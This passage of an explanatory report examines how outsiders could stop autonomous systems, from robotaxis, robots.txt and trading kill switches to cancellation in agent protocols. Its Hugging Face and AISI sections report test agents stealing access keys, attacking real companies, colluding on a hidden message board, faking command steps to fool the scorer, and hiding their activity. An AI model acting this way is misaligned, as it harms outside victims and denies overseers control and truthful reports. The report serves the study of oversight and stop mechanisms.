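The companies have a reasonable case for their own designs. Requiring a steering wheel would give responders a familiar control but rule out cars like Zoox's. Remote staff can move a car without anyone getting into it, which was an advantage in the smoke in Las Vegas. Training can also make up for some of the differences between cars. Waymo reports that it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. FireRescue1 describes an online course that Waymo has also developed, which covers subjects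 such as freeing passengers and disconnecting the battery.

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* to setting fixed mandates after the DMV had already taken public comments on three drafts of its own rules. At the time, the bill required technicians to work for the manufacturer or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians. The Assembly's communications committee called this requirement "seemingly arbitrary" because a small towing firm might reach the scene sooner. The final law lets some towing firms with public contracts do the work.

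California's firefighters' union and police chiefs' association still supported SB 1246. Cortese argued that crews needed "a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail". Training doesn't help an officer when a robotaxi needs authorisation from someone who isn't answering, and crews have to learn a new procedure for every company and perhaps every new model. The December power cut is evidence for the crews' position. A remote operator may be better than a switch when one car is in trouble, but when hundreds are, crews can use a switch without waiting on hold.

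SB 1246 tries to fix this by requiring companies to have enough staff and communications capacity for the largest number of cars that might need help at once. It makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure, which the companies can't control, cuts off the cars. But a storm or an earthquake could bring down the phone network just when crews most need clear streets, and a car with neither a connection nor manual controls would be stuck until a technician or tow truck arrived.

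Attackers could also target the remote link. California requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands" (California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*). People can also give false commands by phone. Tesla's 2025 plan asked anyone who wanted an area closed for a name, an agency and a badge number, but an impostor could supply all three unless Tesla checked them.

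Federal law may be one reason California regulates the phone line more closely than the car. Vehicle design is mainly NHTSA's responsibility, and federal law could override even the voice-link requirement, according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm publication. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would set nationwide standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). National rules could also cover the remote staff. An investigation by Senator Markey (2026) found that companies differed in where these staff work, what qualifications they have and how much connection delay the companies allow.

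Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis blocked responders. It requires companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026)). Companies' procedures can still differ. Waymo's protocol starts with general orientation and then covers particular scenarios and hazards, while Tesla's uses the rescue-sheet headings, so a Texas officer has to look in a different place in each for the same information.

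UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers automated lane-keeping in cars whose driver must take over when asked. An officer can speak to the driver of such a car, but the regulation is of little help when the car is empty. A UN body has since worked on rules for fully driverless vehicles.

A rule like California's would be harder to apply to AI agents. A responder can usually see whose robotaxi is in the way, and the company that answers the phone can control the car. E would not know whom to call, and even a vendor that answered within 30 seconds could not cancel the bookings.

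## Two precedents in software: robots.txt and trading kill switches

A website owner can use a small text file called robots.txt to tell every company's crawlers to stay out, without knowing who runs them. Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically, for instance to build a search index. AI companies can ignore the file, and several do. A trading firm has much less choice when its software goes wrong, because a stock exchange can cancel its orders and cut it off.

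### A notice in three lines

Martijn Koster created robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed a website he ran. Search engines adopted it informally. It became a formal standard only in September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309.

The file has the same name and location on every site, so a crawler can always find it. If D, the reservation website, wanted crawlers to leave its booking pages alone but still read the help page, its file could be:

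```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /bookings/
Allow: /bookings/help
```

The asterisk means the rules apply to every crawler. D could name a single crawler there instead. The second line closes the booking pages and the third reopens the help page. If two rules conflict, the longer, more specific one takes precedence.

The standard also covers what happens when a crawler can't get the file. If D doesn't have one, crawlers may go anywhere. If D's server is failing, they must assume the whole site is closed, which is a sensible safe state because extra visits could make the failure worse. But a crawler may keep using an old copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so D couldn't count on a new rule taking effect right away in an emergency.

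A robots.txt file also can't keep a crawler out. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". It recommends access controls for private pages, partly because anyone can read the file and find the addresses listed in it.

Many sites still rely on robots.txt. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% of the leading sites it checked banned AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2% banned all bots.

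### How often AI companies ignore the file

AI companies run crawlers that collect pages in bulk for training or search. They also run fetchers, which load a page when a user asks a question. Most of the current dispute is about fetchers.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested fetchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI between September and November 2026. They put pages with secret codes on two websites of their own, asked each company's model for the codes, and watched the server logs. A tag in each page's address showed which company's fetcher had requested it.

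Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested it, and the researchers could trace no requests to xAI. The file on the test sites allowed every crawler, so no fetcher broke a ban, but a fetcher that never reads the file is unlikely to obey one.

The researchers also tested Retry-After, a signal an overloaded server can send to specify how long a program should wait before retrying. They set it to ten seconds, and no fetcher waited that long and then retried. After one kind of error, OpenAI's fetcher retried early, Anthropic's didn't retry, and xAI's sent several overlapping requests, as it usually did.

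TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots, found that about 15% of the AI fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages that the sites had closed to them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. Three bots, including OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, did this on nearly half of the European sites that had banned them by name.

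Earlier TollBit figures cover all AI bots. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of their requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. By the fourth quarter, the share was 30%, according to Digiday. The 15% figure for 2026 covers only fetchers and only European sites, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved.

TollBit has a commercial interest in high numbers, and it counts every request for a closed page as a bypass, even if the company behind the bot never promised to obey robots.txt. PPC Land (2026) points out that a low count can also be misleading. Only 9% of European sites ban Anthropic's fetcher, so it has few chances to bypass a ban.

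### The exemption for users

OpenAI says in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its visits. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 the company dropped an earlier commitment to obey the file. Google promises that its common crawlers always respect robots.txt on automatic visits, but its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore" it. Perplexity takes the same view as OpenAI, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file.

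The argument has some merit. Koster wanted to control programs that crawled whole sites, and nobody expects a person using a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. The standard defines crawlers as automated clients but doesn't address a program that fetches one page at someone's request.

Unlike a browser, though, a fetcher can serve more people than the user who made the request. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other customers' questions, so many people can get answers from a site without ever visiting it.

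Exempting agents that act for a user would also mean that a stop notice could stop few AI agents, because nearly all of them act for somebody. B's booking agent was working for B when it filled E's restaurant with bookings for guests who didn't exist, so the exemption would have excused it from E's stop notice.

### Signed requests

A site can refuse a bot's requests instead of relying on the bot to stay away. Cloudflare, whose network handles more than 20% of web domains, lets its customers do this. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked AI training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, though only for newly added domains. PPC Land describes this as replacing a control that bot operators can ignore with one they can't.

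But the site, or Cloudflare, first has to recognise the bot. Programs usually identify themselves with a name that any other program can copy. xAI's fetcher sends the name of an ordinary browser, and Chen and colleagues traced its requests to more than a thousand networks. Of 100 requests they checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. Blocking the addresses behind the other 62 might also block people.

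An IETF working group, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for bots to prove who they are. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft from September, describe the method:

1. The bot's provider creates a pair of digital keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address that it controls.
2. The bot signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address. The signature should expire within 24 hours.
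3. The site gets the public key from that address and checks the signature. If it is valid, the site can log, limit or block everything signed under that address.

A second draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let the provider publish the bot's purpose and expected request rate along with its keys. Google has been experimenting with signatures for its own web agent, according to TollBit (2026).

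With signatures, D might notice that all the bookings under made-up names at E's restaurant came from one signer, and block that signer. The block would cut off only B's agent if B had its own key, but it would also cut off other travel agencies if A signed for all its customers.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show who operates a bot, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider can abandon one address and set up another. Signing is voluntary, and the method is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. An agent that leaves out the signature and uses an ordinary browser may still pass for a human visitor.

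### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock exchanges don't have this problem, because they know which firm sends each order. But they still can't always prevent a firm's software from doing a lot of damage quickly. On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American-listed shares, caused millions of unwanted trades.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight had put new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function, out of use since 2003, that could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order. Some of that morning's orders activated the function, and it kept buying and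 selling.

Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want, had sold billions more that it didn't own, and lost over $460 million.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or give an automatic warning.

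Knight also had no procedure for halting the software that sent the orders. Its technicians looked for the fault while the trading continued. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too and made things worse.

Cutting the connection between Knight's servers and the market would have stopped the orders without anyone having to find the fault. It wouldn't have reversed completed trades or helped other investors who had traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

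### Rules for cutting a firm off

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. The chief executive has to certify the controls. Knight's certification for 2012 was defective, and the SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

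The American rule is mainly meant to keep bad orders out, although the SEC also found that Knight lacked a procedure for a halt. European law explicitly requires the ability to stop. The EU's MiFID II rules, which have applied since January 2018, require a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. Exchanges must also have their own kill function.

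The European rules also give several parties besides the trading firm a way to stop it. An exchange can suspend a firm's access on its own initiative or at the request of the regulator or the clearing member, which guarantees the firm's trades and could have to pay for them. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, can also request a suspension if its rules provide for this. If the exchange or the regulator initiated the suspension, the exchange can then cancel the firm's remaining orders.

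An ordinary investor who sees a share price jump for no reason isn't on this list. They can complain to a broker or the exchange but can't stop anyone's trading. E would be in the same position under a similar rule for AI agents, unless the rule gave some rights to the people harmed.

### The common cancellation message

Many trading firms and exchanges send orders in a shared format, the Financial Information eXchange (FIX) protocol. Since version 4.3, it has included an Order Mass Cancel Request, which withdraws many orders at once. A number in the message specifies which orders to withdraw. For example, 7 means all the firm's orders on that connection, according to B2BITS, a maker of trading software.

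The exchange must respond immediately. According to OnixS, another software maker, it can accept the request, reject it or confirm that the cancellation is pending. The firm therefore learns whether its stop worked, unlike the passengers who pulled the alarm at Holland Park.

The message cancels only the unfilled part of each order, as InfoReach explains, so completed trades stand. It also doesn't prevent a faulty program from sending new orders. A firm in Knight's situation would have to cut off the program's access as well.

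Exchanges have not all adopted the message in the same form:

| Where | Message | What it can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| FIX standard | Type q | Several kinds of group, such as one type of security, or all the firm's orders on the connection |
| Cboe's futures exchange | Type F, or a separate purge request | Orders on one connection, unless the firm uses a special "purge port" |
| Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange | Type q | Orders for one trading pair, orders from one session, or all the sender's open orders |

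Cboe's *Order Cancel Request* also limits identical mass cancellations to 20 a second on each port. Cboe's *Purge Request Message Fields* describes another format, which uses the exchange's own letter codes to specify what to cancel and how to confirm it. Kraken follows the standard more closely but supports only three kinds of cancellation.

A trading firm can cope with these differences because it knows in advance which exchanges it uses. It can write and test a message for each one, then set up a single button that sends them all. E can't prepare this way for an agent it has never heard of, so a stop command for outsiders would need to be more uniform than the commands traders use.

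### Why traders comply

An exchange can stop a firm from trading without the firm's cooperation, because every order passes through the exchange's systems, which can reject it. The exchange also knows who its members are, and a request to cancel can identify a person as well as a firm. Cboe's *Purge Request*, for example, has a required field for the operator responsible. Regulators can fine firms that neglect their own controls.

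The fine may be the least important of these. Knight's fine was less than 3% of what the firm lost from the trades, so the risk of similar losses gave any broker that had followed the news a much stronger reason to want a working stop. An AI company whose crawler ignores robots.txt has the opposite incentive, because it gets the page while the website pays for the extra traffic. B's position is closer to the AI company's than to Knight's, because the empty tables cost E money and B may not notice them.

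Websites could still copy part of the exchanges' method without waiting for a regulator. Cloudflare is already a gateway for its customers, and it can penalise a bot that misuses its signals by withdrawing the bot's trusted status. In E's case, D is the gateway, since every booking has to go through its site. D could require agents to sign their requests and suspend any signer when E asks, though it would still have to detect agents that pretend to be people.

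## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

An AI agent that logs in with someone else's access key is even harder to recognise than one that omits its signature. In July 2026, hundreds of such agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out without knowing whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had been testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents had attacked a real company.

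In late July, Hugging Face released an in-depth account of the intrusion and OpenAI released seven bullet points, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Two fuller accounts followed on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the METR report. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

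### A weekend in July

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another improvised a message board inside OpenAI's systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attacking agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions.

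The times below are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving in an earlier test run, which they allow to continue |
| 8 July | Agents in a new run reach the internet and start the message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face access keys that users had exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
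| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at about 01:30, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, revealed the intrusion. By then the agents had gone from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers, in less than 13 hours over a Saturday night. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend had probably delayed the company's response.

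To get rid of the agents, Hugging Face closed the route they had used, revoked the stolen keys and rebuilt the affected machines. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's server they were using as a base.

Most of the agents had already stopped by then. All eleven that METR identified as the main organisers had stopped by early Sunday. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know which. Those still running could do serious damage, and early Monday they copied some of Hugging Face's private source code. In all, the agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers the public.

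### What a label would have shown

A common identifier, such as the signed requests the IETF is working on, could have given Hugging Face an early clue. According to METR, some agents contacted the company directly from an OpenAI server, and it rejected some of them as bots. Hugging Face's own investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server, but on 16 July the company still didn't know which model had powered the attack. If that server name had led to a public entry with a staffed telephone number, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI on 13 July.

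On much of the other traffic, an identifier would have been missing or misleading. The agents used the server at Modal when they couldn't reach Hugging Face directly, and requests from there would have carried the identifier of Modal's customer, if they had one. The access keys belonged to real Hugging Face users. Hugging Face might therefore have spent its first hours investigating or blocking people who had done nothing wrong.

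The agents might also have forged the identifier. On 13 July they stole a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal systems and used it to make themselves administrators there. OpenAI would have had to keep any key for signing requests or authorising a stop somewhere the agents couldn't reach.

A labelling rule for commercial products wouldn't have covered most of the agents in the attack, because about 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

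### Two companies in contact

The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI was the source, so the contact didn't help.

On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face keys among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

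A phone number for OpenAI would not have been enough, because Hugging Face had no particular reason to call it. A contact point shared by all vendors, like the chemical industry's hotline, might have worked better. Hugging Face could have sent it the stolen keys and server names on 13 July, and each vendor could have searched its own records for them. OpenAI made the match about a day after its staff started looking. An earlier match would also have helped OpenAI, because on 19 July the agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in its systems.

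A vendor's search can miss incidents, though. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own tests and, on 30 July, reported three cases in which its model Claude had got into outsiders' systems. It didn't find a fourth case, from January, until August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

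Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run on their own computers. Someone at a shared contact point could also have confirmed that Hugging Face was the victim and asked a vendor to lift the block.

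### Would the agents have stopped?

Even if Hugging Face had been able to send the agents a stop command, there is little reason to think they would have obeyed it. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they tended to help one another.

The agents also didn't take the loss of access as a sign to stop. After Hugging Face revoked the keys, one agent considered making a new one, then decided to wait. Another guessed that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. A third posted on the message board that its key no longer worked. Revoking a key is not a command to stop, so these reactions are only indirect evidence of how the agents would have responded to one. The agents sent each other messages such as "HOLD" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with one another's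 work, but this didn't always succeed.

Hugging Face could not have trusted the agents to confirm that they had stopped, either. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed contain faked steps, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The same trick could make a running agent look idle, although all the fakes METR found were small tests aimed at fooling the scorer, not people.

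A command sent to OpenAI's computers instead of to the agents would have had a better chance of working. Sending it by mistake would also have done little harm, since the agents were only taking a test and nobody depended on them.

But OpenAI's staff already had the power to stop the agents. After the alert on 27 June, they traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the server that held the board. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. Stopping the run in June might therefore only have postponed the attack, unless OpenAI had also fixed the problems that let the agents communicate and reach the internet.

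Even after OpenAI decided on a full stop, it took some time to carry it out. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first steps to end the test runs. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a suspicious run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

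Stopping the agents also didn't remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material and code from the earlier attack still in OpenAI's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Anyone who halts an agent may have to clean up after it before it is safe to start another.

### The maintainer's view

In the UK AI Security Institute's test later that month, the outsider was the maintainer of an open-source project on GitHub. The maintainer could see a proposed code change and some accounts that wanted it approved, but presumably did not know that a single agent had made up the people behind them to pass a security test, or that a British government body was running the test.

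Attacks of this kind were not very rare in these tests. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but it misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed.

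The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected that it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. But when someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered continuing under a new name. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the unsanctioned activity to 25–28 July.

AISI's own security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI, though it had 122 runs to deal with, while OpenAI had tens of thousands. GitHub learned of the test from AISI afterwards and helped remove what the agent had left and notify the users the agent had contacted.

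A compulsory label would probably not have helped the maintainer, because an agent that is inventing people is unlikely to label itself. The maintainer could have reported the accounts, and GitHub could have closed them. That would have helped, but it would not have fully stopped the agent, which could open new accounts. The agent had also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Because the agent used Tor, GitHub would have had trouble tracing it to AISI to ask for a complete halt.

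Telling the agent that its targets were real might not have helped much either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other vendors' models. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An outsider's stop would also have to work even when the model doesn't behave as expected.

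### What other incidents add

Hugging Face and the maintainer at least noticed a problem and could protect their own systems. In about 80% of the incidents Perez studied, nobody stopped the AI system. Where stopping it had been possible, people mostly lacked clear authority or, in cases involving agents and physical harms, the technical means.

Perez set the coding rules in advance and had two language models apply them, which protects against mistakes that only one model makes, but not against mistakes that both make. METR used a similar method to analyse OpenAI's transcripts, and one of its AI agents missed a large amount of data while another invented differences between two datasets. Those transcripts were far longer and harder to follow than a typical incident report, so Perez's models probably did better. But they also had to judge whether someone could have stopped a system, and a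 short report may not mention who had the password or the right to use it.

The AI Incident Database collects only harms that someone noticed and reported. It usually omits faulty systems that a person stopped before they did any damage, so the share of all AI failures that nobody stops is probably below 80%. It also omits harms that nobody noticed, which could push the true share back up. Anthropic took about seven months to find its case from January.

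The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into either of Perez's groups. OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to stop its agents. In June its staff misjudged what they were seeing, and in July they didn't know that the agents were attacking another company. Hugging Face knew about the attack but didn't know whom to tell. A stop command would have been little use to Hugging Face without a way to find the agents' owner.

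## Stop functions in today's agent protocols and products

Nearly every stop function for AI agents serves the person or company that set the agent to work. The two main protocols for connecting agents to other software have standard cancel messages that work across vendors, but outsiders like Hugging Face or E can't use them.

### Cancelling a request

Agents from many vendors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to ask other software for data or actions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, after a fourfold increase this year. If D took bookings through MCP, B's program would be the client, which makes requests, and D's would be the server, which carries them out.

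Suppose B's program has asked for a table and wants to withdraw the request before D answers. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026). Over the web, B's program closes the connection on which it is waiting, and D's program must treat that as a cancellation. If both programs run on the same computer, B's sends a short message instead:

```
"method": "notifications/cancelled",
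"params": {"requestId": "47", "reason": "Tour called off"}
```

D's program should then stop working on request 47 and send no answer to it. It may ignore the cancellation message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. B's program gets no confirmation either way, whereas a stock exchange must respond at once to a trading firm's mass cancellation.

Cancelling a request also doesn't cancel a booking it has already made. D probably needs only a second or two to reserve a table, so the request would finish long before anyone at E's restaurant saw the booking. B's agent would have to send a new request to cancel it.

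In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client may cancel only the requests it made itself. D can refuse B's requests, but MCP has no message for telling B's agent to stop. Under the previous version, described in *Cancellation* (2025), either side could send a cancellation, but only for a particular request, not for the agent as a whole. Since July 2026, a server may send one only to close a stream of updates that the client has subscribed to.

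For jobs that take minutes or hours, such as pricing a whole tour, a server can return a task ID right away, and the client can check on the task later or ask to cancel it. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes cancellation as "cooperative", meaning that a server only has to acknowledge the request and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may stay marked as "working" afterwards or finish normally. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it requests cancellation, and then nobody on its side would notice if the work continued.

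A server may also accept the task ID as proof of the caller's right to the task, so a third party must not be able to guess it. This rule keeps strangers from interfering with other people's tasks, but it also keeps E from cancelling a task that belongs to B.

### Delegating to another agent

Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. It lets one agent give work to another, which may come from a different vendor. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organisations support it. In August 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, so a proposal for a common stop function in both protocols could go to one body.

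B's agent might use A2A to have a coach company's agent find a bus. If the tour were called off, B's agent could send a request to cancel the task. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the coach company's agent will try to stop, but "success is not guaranteed". That agent returns the task with its latest status, so B would learn more than from MCP's bare acknowledgement.

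Each agent sets its own rules on who may cancel a task, based for example on the caller's identity or organisation. It must apply them before doing anything that could reveal whether the task exists. It returns the same error for a task that doesn't exist and for one the caller may not see, so E couldn't learn from a failed attempt which was the case. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference page for Google's version, lists the permissions a caller needs to cancel a task.

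A2A has something close to a hazard placard, called an "agent card". An agent that accepts work publishes its card at a fixed address on its website, listing its name, provider, skills and login requirements. Anyone can normally read the card, and it could easily include an emergency contact. But B's booking agent needs no card if it only gives work to other agents. Even if it had one, E would have no way to find it from a restaurant booking.

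The cancel messages differ in how much they require of the receiver:

| Message | Who can send it | What the receiver must do | What the sender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a request (MCP) | The client that made the request | Should stop, with exceptions | Nothing |
| Cancel a task (MCP) | A client that has the task ID | Acknowledge the message | That the message arrived |
| Cancel a task (A2A) | Anyone the receiving agent authorises | Try to stop | The task's latest status |

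The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, lets the receiver decline to cancel but requires it to answer the original request either way. Silence after a cancellation is therefore a sign of trouble in this protocol, although it is normal in MCP. Developers can build these differences into their software, but someone in E's position would need to know which protocol the agent was using to tell whether a stop had worked.

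### Withdrawing an agent's login

D can revoke an agent's access without the agent's cooperation, though the effect may not be immediate. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets B give its agent access to B's account at D without giving it the password. D issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to each request. D often also issues a refresh token, which the agent uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

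*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a program to tell the service that issued its token to cancel that token. The program that holds the token sends the message, so B can use this method to clean up after its agent, but E can't because it has no token.

D can also revoke B's tokens on its own initiative, but this is difficult because many access tokens are self-contained. They carry an expiry time and a digital signature, so D's booking system can check them without looking anything up. According to its documentation, the login product AuthHero doesn't store these tokens and can't revoke them individually. If a program asks it to revoke one, AuthHero accepts the request and does nothing. Auth0, a better-known login service, makes the same trade-off.

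Suppose B's agent gets a one-hour access token at eight on Saturday evening, and D revokes the refresh token at 8.40. The agent can't get another access token, but it can keep booking with the current one until nine. Security guides often recommend access token lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes, which would shorten the delay. D could eliminate the delay by checking every request against a list of blocked accounts, which adds a lookup to each request.

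The delay can be longer if one company handles the login and another provides the service. B's agent might log in through an identity provider that D trusts. If the provider learns at 8.40 that someone has stolen the agent's login, D may not find out. API Evangelist's *Shared Signals Framework* describes a standard that lets one service notify another that a session has ended or that someone has taken over an account. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, announced the approval of this standard and two related specifications.

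*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a "session revoked" message that identifies the sender, the recipient and the session. The sender can add the time and the reason, with separate explanations for administrators and users in several languages. The sender can use another message to report that the risk from a user has changed, for instance from low to high, so a service could restrict an agent before cutting it off. The standard covers "human or robotic users", so companies can already apply it to agents.

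These messages pass only between "cooperating" companies that have set up a connection, and E isn't one of them. But if E complained to D, and D was connected to B's identity provider, D could report the agent as high-risk. The provider could then decide to end the agent's access to every service that relies on that login.

Companies also have to implement the messages in compatible ways, and the rules for that aren't final. In September 2026, after reviewers commented, a working group decided to revise the rules and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

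Standards writers are adapting this machinery to agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, treats agents' logins, permissions and identity as unsolved foundational problems. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from June, proposes that agents reuse OAuth and shared signals instead of a new system. It also calls for audit logs that record the person or system an agent is acting for. Such a log would help D trace the made-up names at E's restaurant to a single customer, B.

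### Switches on sale

On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released an "AI Kill Switch" for businesses. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch blocks an agent's access to its models at a gateway, a server that carries the agent's requests to them. The gateway can be CrowdStrike's own or another company's. A business that sends all its agents' requests through one gateway could presumably stop them all in the same way, whichever vendors made the models.

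The switch doesn't yet reach the other parts of an agent. CrowdStrike is still developing controls for computers, cloud services, logins, business applications and browsers. It plans to add a way to end processes on a computer soon but has given no date. CrowdStrike (2026) presents the release as a foundation for wider containment. The switch probably wouldn't stop an agent that reached its model by another route. The announcement is evidence of what CrowdStrike sells, but only tests could show how reliably the switch stops an agent.

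A simpler proposal is a text file that developers add to an agent's files. The template in KILLSWITCH.md's *AI Agent Emergency Stop Protocol* (2026) limits the agent to $50 of spending and five failures in a row, and forbids actions such as deleting a database or sending bulk email. It defines three levels of stop: slow down, pause and notify someone, and shut down after saving the agent's state. Companion files cover the project's safe state and permanent shutdowns, after which only a person may restart the agent.

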